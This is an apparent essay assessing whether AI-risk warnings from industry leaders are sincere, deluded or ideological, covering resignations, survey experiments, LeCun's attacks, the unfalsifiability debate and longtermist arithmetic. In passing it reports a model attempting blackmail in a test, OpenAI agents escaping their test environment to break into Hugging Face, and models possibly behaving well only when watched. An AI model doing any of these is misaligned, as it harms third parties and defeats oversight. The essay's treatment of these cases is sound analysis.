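Experts can be independent of the companies without being independent of one another. In Talking Points Memo's *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators*, Marshall describes reading a report from the RAND Corporation, a think tank with close ties to the US government, after a friend told him that the risks might be real. He agreed that they might be and liked the report's recommendations, but found that most of its footnotes led back to a small circle around Yudkowsky, Ord, MacAskill and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Ten reports that rely on the same few authors are much weaker evidence than ten separate investigations. This is a good reason to examine those authors' arguments, but it is not evidence that anyone is lying for money.

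### Before there was money in it

On 27 October 2013, Dario Amodei spent hours discussing AI safety strategy with Yudkowsky and others. Alexander links to the 62-page transcript. OpenAI did not exist yet, and Amodei did not work in technology.

In July 2017 Amodei, by then an OpenAI employee, told the careers podcast 80,000 Hours that he mainly worked on safety, in a team that so far included only himself and Christiano. He feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety to get ahead, and hoped to persuade them to cooperate. That year, according to a New Yorker article that Alexander quotes, Amodei hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body modelled on NATO. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. The coordinated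 slowdown that Amodei called for in September 2026 is recognisably the same idea as the cooperation between companies proposed in 2017.

Altman's record goes back nearly as far. In a February 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He co-founded OpenAI that December, so he may already have been thinking about a company when he wrote the post. That makes his record weaker evidence than Amodei's.

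Alexander slightly overstates the case when he says the leaders gave "the exact same warnings" in those days. The passages he quotes from 2017 are about racing and safety, and contain no estimate of the chance that everyone dies. They do show that Amodei took the danger seriously well before he could profit from it, so his later fortune cannot have caused the belief.

Self-interest may have affected how the people who now run AI companies acted on their early fear of superintelligence. A person who feared superintelligence in 2013 could have campaigned against it, studied it at a university or founded a company to build it first. Many people shared the fear, but those who now run AI companies decided that worried people should do the building. That conclusion has since made them extremely rich. They may have reached it honestly, but anyone in their position would find it hard to reconsider,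 and their statements from 2013 can't show how hard they have tried.

Amodei's change of mind about a pause shows why it is hard to distinguish concern about safety from self-interest. In 2023 Anthropic was behind OpenAI, and a halt would have kept it there. In 2026 it is at or near the front. His explanation, that the models of 2023 were too weak to learn much from, is reasonable, but an entirely selfish chief executive would have changed his mind at the same time. To tell the two motives apart, an observer needs cases in which the safety argument and the company's interest favor opposite decisions.

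### Whether the plot would work

In a post on 14 September 2026, President Trump called the fear of AI destroying humanity a hoax and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", as Stan reported in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (2026). Trump unintentionally supported Alexander's case, because people who invent a hoax for profit do not usually choose one that would bankrupt them. If the regulation really would ruin the companies, their leaders are most likely asking for it because they are frightened.

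The regulation may be milder than Trump supposed. The capture explanation predicts rules that a large company can easily afford, so the details of each proposal matter. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July letter from employees of AI companies, is awkward for critics because it would help to slow work that the signatories' own employers do. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. A slowdown at the frontier could still benefit whichever company is leading when it starts, so the letter does not rule out capture. But it is much harder to explain as advertising, because the signatories were asking for the means to delay their own product.

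It is also difficult to explain the warnings as advertising because they come mainly from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and from Musk, while most executives at the larger technology companies play down the risk of extinction or dismiss it. Those companies have as much to gain from a reputation for powerful products, but their executives evidently do not think warning of extinction would earn them one.

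Some warnings also make poor publicity. An advertiser would want customers to think that the product is immensely powerful and that its maker has it under control. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at over 10% and admitted that the company had no plan yet, which makes the technology sound powerful but doesn't suggest that Anthropic has it under control. Amodei's essays are easier to read as marketing, since a customer could conclude that Anthropic is the careful supplier in a dangerous business.

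According to Coxon's posts, which Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collects, executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and express more fear in private. If the warnings were advertising, they would express more fear in public. Coxon had just left his employer in anger and had no reason to flatter it, and colleagues who had stayed backed him up. Anna Wang, who has worked at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, called the fear common among her peers. These people all belong to one professional circle, but they spoke independently of the companies' press offices, and some of what they said embarrassed the companies.

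The best remaining version of the charge could be true even if nobody is plotting or lying. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely than others to fear it, to found companies, and to win over investors who want to hear that prediction. Investors therefore end up funding sincere believers. On this account, Amodei believes what he says, and his company grows partly because of what he believes. Alexander's evidence does not address this possibility, because he set out to refute people who say the leaders are pretending.

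### What people have given up

Some people have paid to give a warning. The dates and sums below come from Alexander and Lichtenberg.

| Who | When | Company | What it cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | May 2023 | Google | His job, at the age of 75 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2024 | OpenAI | A risk of losing $2 million in equity |
| Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever | May 2024 | OpenAI | Senior posts |
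| Mrinank Sharma | February 2026 | Anthropic | A job on the safeguards team |
| Jacob Coxon | 8 September 2026 | Anthropic | Probably millions of dollars in equity |

Kokotajlo's case is the most informative, because he could have kept his shares and left quietly by signing a promise not to disparage OpenAI, as the company wanted. He refused so that he would be free to criticise it. His refusal is evidence against the charge of self-interest whether or not he lost the money in the end, because he stood to lose it when he refused.

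The others are harder to judge. Alexander's figure of "millions" for Coxon is a guess, and employees who leave a company usually keep the shares they have already earned and lose only the rest. Coxon, who was 27, also gained an audience few researchers have when he appeared on CNN the next day. Hinton was past the age when most people retire, so he gave up less by leaving than a younger person would have, but he could have retired without telling anyone that his life's work might be a disaster.

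These resignations are good evidence that those who resigned were sincere. But critics mostly accuse executives, who have kept their jobs and shares. Drake Thomas, an employee who stayed at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival and expected many colleagues to feel the same. Zeteo asked whether they would do so when Anthropic's planned stock market listing brings in billions. The taunt is fair, because Thomas gave up nothing by making the promise. But no one is offering him that trade. If he thinks his work at Anthropic reduces the danger, he may also think that giving up his shares and leaving would lower the chance of survival.

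Anthropic has made one sacrifice that outsiders can examine. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next large model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Amodei said no incident had forced the decision.

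Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, after leaving OpenAI. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), its forecasters estimate that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, as does its competitors' work.

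The estimate measures the delay's benefit to the world, while a test of sincerity depends on the cost to Anthropic, though critics could still take the estimate as proof that the delay was for show. Starting six weeks late could be expensive for a company whose rivals release a new model every few months, even if it barely improves safety. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay itself and is using the time for security work it may have wanted to do anyway. The announcement also suits Anthropic's marketing of itself as the careful company. The delay is some evidence that Amodei means what he says about slowing down, though weaker evidence than a delay long enough to lose customers would be. He would also expect the benefit to be small, since he has argued all along that the whole industry has to slow down together.

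### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other harms

The distraction explanation depends on warnings of extinction drawing people's attention away from present harms, which researchers can test without knowing anyone's motives. Two early tests, by Grunewald and Friedrich, found no sign that concern about extinction reduced support for work on present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich have since run a much larger test, which they describe in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025).

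Three preregistered online experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They then said how much various dangers worried them. If the distraction explanation is right, people who had read about catastrophe should have cared less about harms such as bias and misinformation. They did become more worried about catastrophe, but their concern about immediate harms did not fall. That concern had plenty of room to fall, because participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about extinction to begin with.

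That is strong evidence about how a few headlines affect members of the public, but much weaker evidence about legislators or newspapers. A survey respondent can be very worried about everything. A legislative committee has limited days for hearings, an editor has one front page, and a foundation that spends a million dollars on alignment research cannot spend it on auditing police software. Attention is scarce in those places, and critics of the extinction statement were thinking of them more than of survey respondents. Grunewald's figures for 2023 are only a start on testing the critics' complaint, which would require counting hearings, bills, articles and grants before and after the big warnings and estimating what would have happened without them.

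Public opinion in 2026 fits the distraction explanation poorly. Lichtenberg reports a poll, taken shortly before Coxon resigned, in which 77% of respondents were worried that electricity rates would rise. Local opponents had already blocked or delayed at least 75 data centre projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of the year. So anger about a present harm came first, and it seems to have brought the extinction warnings a larger audience. By the autumn voters had shown no sign of losing interest in their electricity bills, though the warnings could still displace that anger.

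The explanation also assumes that company leaders want to distract the public from what AI does to ordinary people. Amodei, however, keeps telling the public that AI will wipe out half of entry-level office jobs. Even if these forecasts are sales talk, as LeCun believes, they draw attention to the harm that workers fear most.

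## The charge of delusion

Many critics think AI risk advocates are sincere but mistaken. In June 2025 a Threads user asked Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, whether Dario Amodei was an "AI doomer", an "AI hyper" or both. LeCun replied that Amodei was a doomer who kept working on AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly what people can). According to The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split*, LeCun saw only two possible explanations. Either Amodei was "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt", or he had a "huge superiority complex" and thought nobody else was enlightened enough to have such a tool. LeCun added that Amodei was "deluded about the dangers and power of current AI systems".

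These diagnoses do not all fit together, because if Amodei is dishonest about the danger, he does not believe his own warning, whereas if he is deluded, he does. He could exaggerate a danger he partly believes in, but the more LeCun relies on one explanation, the less he needs the other. Moral corruption fits better with delusion, since someone who wrongly thought his product might kill everyone, and built it anyway to get rich, would be corrupt even if the product was harmless. The superiority complex also requires sincerity, because Amodei would have to think AI dangerous before he could think other people unfit to handle it.

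LeCun also left out Amodei's own explanation, which is that less careful people would carry on if he stopped. To believe that, Amodei only needs to think that Anthropic is somewhat more careful than whoever would replace it. The belief is convenient for him and may be wrong, but he could hold it without being dishonest or unusually vain.

LeCun has since changed his emphasis. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that Amodei was "completely deluded" and "crazy", and that talk of AI killing everyone was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Seven weeks later, he accused Amodei on X of deliberately hyping the dangers ever since GPT-2 "so that open models would be made illegal" and Amodei would stay in control. Anthropic replied that it had never sought a ban, Faisal (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's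 Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*.

The reference to GPT-2 is useful because a person's past warnings are a fair test of whether he tends to overrate danger. In February 2019, when Amodei was a research executive at OpenAI, the company withheld the full version of this language model for fear that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. New Scientist called the fears exaggerated the next day. Cornell researchers later rated the credibility of the model's writing at 6.91 out of ten for the full version and 6.72 for a version half its size, according to *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. OpenAI had already released the smaller version, so it gained little by withholding the larger one. This counts somewhat against Amodei's judgement. But OpenAI was worried about fake news, not extinction, and scores of nearly seven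 for both versions do little to show that the worry was foolish.

### Huang's accusation and Amodei's answer

Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, made a related accusation about power. On the Big Technology podcast on 30 July 2025, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, summarised Huang as saying that Amodei thinks only he can build AI safely "and therefore wants to control the entire industry". Amodei called this "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard" and denied ever saying anything like it, according to Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*.

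Amodei was also angry at being called a doomer. His father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to roughly 95% within three or four years, and Amodei said this had taught him how urgent the benefits of AI are. In the same interview he dismissed the argument that nobody can build AI safely as "nonsense". Someone who wants cures quickly has a reason not to invent dangers that would delay them, so the story makes his warnings a little more credible. It doesn't answer the other half of LeCun's complaint, that Amodei is deluded about AI's power, because someone who lost his father just before a cure arrived might well hope for too much from a technology that could lead to cures.

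Huang's accusation concerns Amodei's motives, which are easier to judge from his proposals than from his character. Anthropic pointed out that he had asked for a national transparency standard that would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals. Someone trying to take over an industry would be unlikely to start by proposing such a rule, although a rule that binds every company can still burden the small ones most. Nvidia responded by alleging regulatory capture. It has its own interest in the dispute, because it sells chips and Anthropic supports export controls on them.

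If Amodei is mistaken about the danger, so are many other people, including some who dislike him. Vanity on his part would not explain their mistake. Critics have proposed several more general causes.

### Prophecy and religion

In November 2026, LeCun described the circle around Amodei as a messianic cult that wants to save humanity from itself. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, had earlier applied the word "cult" both to people who expect AI to kill them and to people who expect it to bring paradise. In The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*, he calls both groups eschatological, which means concerned with the end of the world. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* offers a history of how such beliefs could have developed, in which mathematicians speculated in the 1960s about machines that improve themselves, and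 futurists repeated the speculation until it "acquired the weight of prophecy".

Warnings of AI catastrophe do resemble apocalyptic stories. Advocates describe a being far more powerful than humans, a moment after which nothing can be undone, and a small group of people who saw it coming. In an essay for the US Social Science Research Council, Ruby Thelot concludes from such similarities that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". That conclusion does not follow. A taste for apocalypse may explain why a story spreads, but a story that fits the pattern can still describe a real danger, as warnings of nuclear war do.

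A better argument is that people have announced the end of the world many times and have always been wrong, so a new announcement deserves a low starting probability. That seems right, but the perfect record is weaker evidence than it appears, because nobody would have survived to record a correct prediction of extinction. Most earlier prophets also cited revelation, while people who warn of AI catastrophe cite machines that others can examine.

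To show that advocates think like a cult, a critic would need evidence about how they handle doubt, such as members losing standing for disagreeing, or failed predictions that change no one's mind. Advocates' public disagreements are evidence against the charge. Soares and Amodei harshly reject each other's conclusions, and advocates' estimates of the chance of catastrophe range from a few per cent to near certainty. Cults also split, but a movement that disagrees this much about its central claim is not enforcing a doctrine effectively.

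### A small circle

People who mostly talk to each other can come to share a mistaken belief even without a doctrine. They hear the same arguments from people they respect, take each other's agreement as confirmation, and assume that outsiders who disagree have not understood. LeCun thinks effective altruism (EA) has had this effect inside the AI companies. He told Forlini that Amodei tries to distance himself from Open Philanthropy, an EA-aligned funder, but is "totally into it". Amodei denies being an adherent of EA. LeCun also noted that Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021.

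Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, makes a more careful version of the point. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he accepts that Jacob Coxon told the truth about what his colleagues at OpenAI and Anthropic believe. But Marcus sees less reason to trust people at these companies on matters outside their technical field, and a forecast of human extinction depends on many such matters, including how wars go.

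Surveys of AI researchers have found worry well beyond any one group, so insulation does not seem to be the whole explanation. The *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024) found that about 40% of the students surveyed agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, and that those who had taken a computer science class in AI were more likely to agree than those who had not. This counts against the view that a little technical knowledge cures the fear, although students who already worry about AI may choose such classes, and the classes may be where they meet the circle.

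Insulation more plausibly explains the high estimates. An outsider who gives catastrophe a 5% chance and an insider who gives it 50% may have read the same arguments, but the insider has spent years among people who find 50% unremarkable. Researchers could test this by paying informed outsiders to study the arguments for several weeks and then asking for their estimates. If the outsiders stayed near 5%, the insiders would need to explain why their own estimates are so much higher.

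Criticism does reach the advocates. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) is one of the fiercest attacks on their best-known book, and a member of the Effective Altruism Forum who liked the paper promptly reposted it there in full. The same member offered to bet up to $10,000 that AI will advance more slowly than many advocates expect.

### Arguments that nothing could refute

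Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, begin by saying that their critics accuse them of working to destroy the world. They criticize *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares. The book argues that training an AI to behave in a certain way does not determine what it will want, much as natural selection produced people who love ice cream, which nobody could have predicted. It concludes that an AI trained by present methods would end up with strange preferences and, once powerful enough, would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

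Barnett and colleagues think the book treats evidence in a way that makes its theory unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation would count against it. When AI models behave badly, Yudkowsky and Soares cite this as support. Their examples include Claude attempting blackmail in a test and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". When models behave well, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that companies trained them to seem friendly, so the good behaviour reveals little. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could be just as suspicious of a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. The cookies might be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence.

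They also object that evolution can shape a brain only through the genome, which holds far less information than the brain, while the usual method of training AI adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think this makes training more like raising a child, and children raised to think something is wrong generally come to believe it. They reject the book's claim that humanity will get only one try, because they expect a long period in which AI can sometimes, but not always, resist control. Developers can use that period to find and fix problems, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

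The complaint about evidence is partly unfair, because people can be right to learn much more from a model's bad behaviour than from its good behaviour. Suppose that 99% of safe models would pass some test of good behaviour, and that 95% of dangerous models would pass it too, because both kinds have had similar training. A pass then multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by 0.96, which barely changes them, while a failure multiplies them by five.

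But small amounts of evidence add up. If a model passed a hundred such tests, and each result was independent of the others, the odds that it was dangerous would fall by a factor of about 60. Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use these models every day without catching them in a plot, and on this reasoning that should count for a lot. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires that the results not be independent. This would be the case if a dangerous model behaved well whenever it was too weak to gain anything by behaving badly, since it would then pass all hundred tests for the same reason. The dispute about falsifiability is about how likely that is, and both sides can look for evidence by testing whether models behave differently when nothing suggests they are being watched.

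Advocates have given several replies. One commenter on the Forum argued that some dangerous behaviour should appear only in very capable systems, so both sides expect it to be absent from weaker ones. The commenter added that when researchers do induce the behaviour in a laboratory, sceptics call the set-up artificial. Another commenter thought the word "alien" was a distraction, because a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous too. That seems a good answer to the claim of Barnett and colleagues that Grok's outburst was human behaviour rather than alien, since the human it resembled was Hitler.

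Some advocates go further and argue that falsifiability is a relation between two theories. If pessimists and optimists expect the same events right up to the end, neither can accuse the other of making no predictions. *Falsifiability is not symmetric* rejects this. "The sky is green" and "the sky is not green" each rule something out, while "the sky could be green or not green" rules out nothing, whatever theory it is compared with. By that standard Yudkowsky and Soares do have a falsifiable theory, because it would be refuted if someone built a superintelligence with present methods and everyone survived, but nobody can run that test safely.

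So the objection is a good reason to distrust near certainty, but not to think that the danger is unreal. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a response to Barnett and colleagues from someone optimistic about AI safety, likewise says that an argument can be hard to test and thinly supported and still be right. Yudkowsky has said that the end of a process can be easier to predict than the path to it, and this is sometimes true. Anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in warm water without predicting its shape a minute later. But people are confident about ice because they have seen it melt many times, and no one has seen a superintelligence. An advocate who gives catastrophe a 10% chance needs the theory only to be plausible, so much of the criticism does not apply to that position.

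### A worldview in place of an argument

Barnett and colleagues call the method of Yudkowsky and Soares's book closer to theology than to science. Sigal Samuel, a Vox journalist trained in philosophy, found the same difficulty with both sides of the debate. In *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview*, she compares reading the two sides to looking at the drawing that can be seen as a rabbit or a duck. Catastrophe seemed likely while she read Yudkowsky and Soares. When she turned to writers who see AI as a normal technology, like electricity, their view seemed likely too, and she found it oddly hard to weigh the two together.

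She concludes that they are rival worldviews, each a mutually supporting set of basic assumptions, evidence and ways of interpreting it, methods of prediction, and values. A reader who looks only at the finished story may miss a faulty part or a value they reject. Yudkowsky, for instance, still wants superintelligence eventually, so that humanity can settle other solar systems before the sun dies. Someone who doesn't care about colonising the galaxy might suspect that the rest of his case depends on that goal.

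A reviewer for Arc strongly disagrees with the authors' transhumanism, their hope that technology will carry people beyond present human limits, but still thinks it would be unwise to dismiss their argument. Evidently, someone can take the fear seriously without sharing the hope. Grace and colleagues found that many AI researchers who gave high odds to very bad outcomes also gave high odds to very good ones. This suggests that many people hold parts of both views, which few would do if the views were as separate as the rabbit and the duck. Yudkowsky's history also suggests that people can leave a worldview. He began by wanting to hasten superintelligence and, according to Samuel, changed his mind after studying the problem.

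Samuel's description fits the most certain people on each side. Soares told her that the chance of extinction is "above 95 percent" and objected to the word "risk", because nobody in a car heading for a cliff talks about "gravity risk". That comparison works only for people who already believe catastrophe is coming. Both sides could also explain OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face without changing their views. Soares's allies see a system slipping out of human control, and LeCun sees poorly built containment. But her title's phrase "selling a worldview" is harsher than her argument, which applies to people who expect AI to be normal as much as to people who expect it to be fatal.

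### What the message does to believers

LeCun and Chollet also say the warnings harm the people who believe them. LeCun thinks most people feel powerless when told that doom is coming, and that pessimists "just get depressed and give up". Chollet says he sometimes hears from people so sure they will die within 10 to 20 years that they have stopped saving for retirement, and from others who have stopped because they expect AI to make everyone rich.

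Their remarks followed an X user's screenshots of a handful of posts from the Discord chat server of the protest group PauseAI. In them, members described "months of grief", trouble sleeping and eating, and six months of panic. These people were plainly suffering. But someone had picked the posts to make a point, from a forum that attracts the most worried people, and the person who shared them conceded that not everyone in the group was affected in the same way. One member had reminded the others that experts are often wrong. The screenshots can't show how common such distress is, or whether the warnings caused it or attracted people who were already anxious.

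Other evidence is not much better. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes a young user who panicked about the future after hearing experts discuss extinction, but one case does not show how common this is. Hajek, Zwar and colleagues (2025), in *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German*, surveyed 3,270 adults in Germany and found that people with more anxiety about AI tended to have more symptoms of general anxiety (a correlation of 0.34) and depression (0.32). However, their scale hardly covers extinction. Its questions are mostly about concerns such as learning to use AI, losing jobs to it and finding humanoid robots creepy. The highest scores also came from groups such as retired people and those with little education, who are not the people LeCun has in mind.

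People who work on AI safety are a closer match. The Financial Times reported in September 2026 that staff at the British government's AI Security Institute and at the leading companies had sought counselling or taken time off because they feared their work could do serious harm. LeCun cites such troubles as a sign of "paranoia". In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem*, one participant doubted that the work was unusually harmful and compared figures for people in AI safety with figures for PhD students.

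| Problem | People in AI safety | PhD students |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling like an impostor | 60% | 42% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 24% to 26.5% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% | 24% |
| Thoughts of cutting back or leaving | 45% | 51% |

The figures come from different surveys with different questions, and the one for lonely students dates from the pandemic, so the small gaps mean little. PhD students are also an unhappy comparison group. Still, the table suggests that much of the distress in AI safety could come from insecure, competitive work rather than fear of catastrophe.

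Better evidence that the warnings cause harm would still leave open whether they are true, since a correct diagnosis can also frighten a patient badly. Proof of widespread harm would be a reason to give the warnings more carefully and to include something people can do about the danger. It would be a reason not to give them only if the danger were small or nobody could act on it, both of which are disputed.

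### Whether AI is too weak to worry about

LeCun based his 2025 charge that Amodei was deluded on the view that language models struggle with basic logic, cannot plan anything complex, and give convincing answers only on subjects their training data covers. Events in 2026 have made that view outdated. In November Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859 and whose proof was not in any training data. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Earlier, in July, OpenAI's agents had got out of their test environment and broken into Hugging Face. LeCun says that the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the test environment was "leaky and horribly designed". That may explain how they got out,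 but agents that could not plan could not then have broken into another company.

Other sceptical claims are still defensible. The break-in may well have been preventable, and it was the kind of early, correctable failure that Barnett and colleagues expected. The computer scientist Cal Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence and that enlarging language models will not be nearly enough. He blames the break-in on people who believe that humanity's fate depends on winning a race, and who therefore worry less about the damage they do. One of his readers objected that AI had gone from failing almost all of ARC-AGI-3, a difficult reasoning test, to solving it within the year. Newport could answer that tests and proofs suit AI unusually well because a computer can check the result, while a machine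 has no comparable way to check whether its plan to take over a country is working. His claim is harder to defend than it was in 2024, but a proof in number theory does not refute it.

Great ability alone does not establish a risk of extinction, because a machine would also need a reason to act against people and the means to succeed. Marcus says he has never seen anyone explain with any sophistication how a hostile superintelligence would get from wanting humans gone to killing every one of them. Another of Newport's readers tried, imagining an attack on electricity, water and telecommunications that emptied the shops within weeks and starved most people within months. Some people would survive that attack, so Marcus's objection to the claim that everyone will die still holds. His objection is weaker against the other outcome that advocates fear, a permanent loss of human control, because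 a machine could bring that about without killing everyone.

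## The charge of ideology: longtermism, TESCREAL and the attacks of 2026

Other critics accept that AI risk advocates sincerely want to help people, but say they follow a moral theory that ranks people who may never exist above people who are alive. In one week of September 2026, the former longtermist Émile Torres and several allies of President Trump published versions of this complaint, although Torres wants advanced AI stopped and Trump's allies want companies to build it faster.

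### Bostrom's sum

Longtermists argue that future people matter as much as present ones and could be far more numerous. Critics often illustrate the danger of this view with a calculation from Nick Bostrom's article *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Bostrom supposes that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports at least a billion people at a time, each living for a century, which gives at least 10¹⁶ future lives. He considers the figure conservative because it excludes any future people on other planets and any minds that run on computers.

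Suppose somebody can lower the chance of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Here that is 10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸, or 100 million lives. Someone who cared only about expected lives would choose this imperceptible reduction in risk over saving 99 million people from a famine with certainty.

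The same arithmetic seems to excuse terrible acts. By this reasoning, killing a million people would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than one in ten billion. Nobody can measure so small a change, so nobody could prove a fanatic wrong about it. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an article in the magazine Asterisk that defends longtermists, Brennan quotes Torres as asking "what exactly is off the table" if the end is paradise and can justify the means.

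The sum also magnifies small errors of judgement. A campaigner might be 51% sure that a new law would cut the risk by Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point, and 49% sure that it would raise the risk by the same amount. The expected gain is 2% of 100 million, or two million lives, so by this sum the law is worth passing, even though it is almost as likely to raise the risk as to cut it. If she has slightly overrated her judgement and the true odds are reversed, the law brings an expected loss of two million lives.

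At least one prominent effective altruist was willing to reason this way. Sam Bankman-Fried was a major EA donor who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was later convicted of stealing billions of dollars from its customers. In 2022, while he was still running FTX, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying the only one. Bankman-Fried said, with some caveats, that he would play, and would keep playing. After ten rounds the expected number of Earths has risen by 22%, but the chance that anything survives is about one in 840. Most longtermists cannot have in mind a rule of always playing, because they want above all to avoid extinction and the rule almost guarantees it.

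### How longtermists answer

In the article that presents his sum, Bostrom describes putting existential risk first as a rule of thumb and accepts that people have other moral aims. Many longtermists add side constraints, which are limits on what one may do to people whatever the benefit. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the best-known popular defence of longtermism, warns readers against doing harm even when they expect the best outcome to follow.

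Side constraints forbid killing a million people to make the future safer, but they do not forbid neglect, such as spending a malaria budget on AI research. Brennan quotes Torres as objecting to both, saying that longtermism implies "neglecting or harming current-day people".

Another answer is moral uncertainty. A longtermist who is not sure that longtermism is correct should give some weight to other theories. If she thinks it has only a 10% chance of being right and multiplies its estimates by that chance, Bostrom's tiny change is still worth 10 million lives, and she will still follow longtermism in almost every case. Her uncertainty limits its influence only if she gives each theory something like a share of her budget. Large EA funders do roughly that. Brennan describes a "portfolio" approach, in which they support some charities that help people now and others meant to help future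 generations.

Philosophers use the term "Pascal's mugging" for arguments in which a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweighs everything else. In the usual story, an unarmed mugger asks for a wallet and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow. Brennan says that longtermist philosophers mostly regard such arguments as paradoxes to solve, and cites *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas.

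In the paradox, a person is guaranteed a benefit, such as saving a thousand lives, and is offered a series of trades. Each trade reduces the chance of getting the benefit by 1% of its current level but makes the benefit ten times as large. Every trade looks worthwhile, yet after 2,000 of them the person has swapped a certainty for a chance of less than one in 500 million. Anyone who dislikes that result has to either refuse a huge gain at some point because of a slight extra risk, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. Critics of longtermism face the same choice, so the paradox is a particular problem for longtermists only because they are unusually inclined to act on their philosophy.

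Effective altruists call refusing to follow an argument any further "getting off the crazy train". Brennan thinks people should get off well before genocide, because anyone who concludes that a genocide is justified is much more likely to be mistaken than right. But Brennan admits that nobody can give a principled reason for getting off at one stop instead of another, and that everyone becomes uncomfortable when asked. Brennan therefore concedes a good deal to the critics by telling them to rely on the good sense of longtermists instead of on longtermist theory.

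Many AI risk advocates, however, do not need the theory. Suppose AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone, and a law would reduce that chance by a tenth, or half a percentage point. The table compares this law with Bostrom's tiny change.

| Reduction in the chance of extinction | Expected lives saved among the 8 billion people alive now | Expected lives saved among 10¹⁶ future people |
|---|---|---|
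| One millionth of a percentage point | 80 | 100 million |
| Half a percentage point | 40 million | 50 trillion |

The tiny change matters only to someone who counts future people. The law would matter to almost anyone who believed the 5%. Most advocates give estimates of that size or far larger, and Brennan says no significant number of people have rearranged their lives around a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe. In their case, the real dispute is over the 5% and the tenth, both of which are guesses.

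Brennan concludes that Torres and the longtermists disagree about facts and that the philosophy "doesn't really enter into it". But Brennan's own example of climate change shows that the philosophy also matters. Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change will cause extinction at one in a thousand. Brennan thinks that, given this estimate, someone who is not a longtermist might give climate change a bit more priority, while a longtermist should seriously consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes.

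Philosophy also affects how long a pause in AI development would be worthwhile. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean six million more deaths. Someone who counts only living people would then accept a delay of nearly seven years in return for the half-point reduction, while someone who counts Bostrom's future people would accept more than eight million years. Bostrom's own 2003 estimate was similar: a reduction of one percentage point was worth a delay of over ten million years. So a person with a terminal illness has good reason to ask whether an advocate of a long pause is a longtermist.

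### The TESCREAL argument

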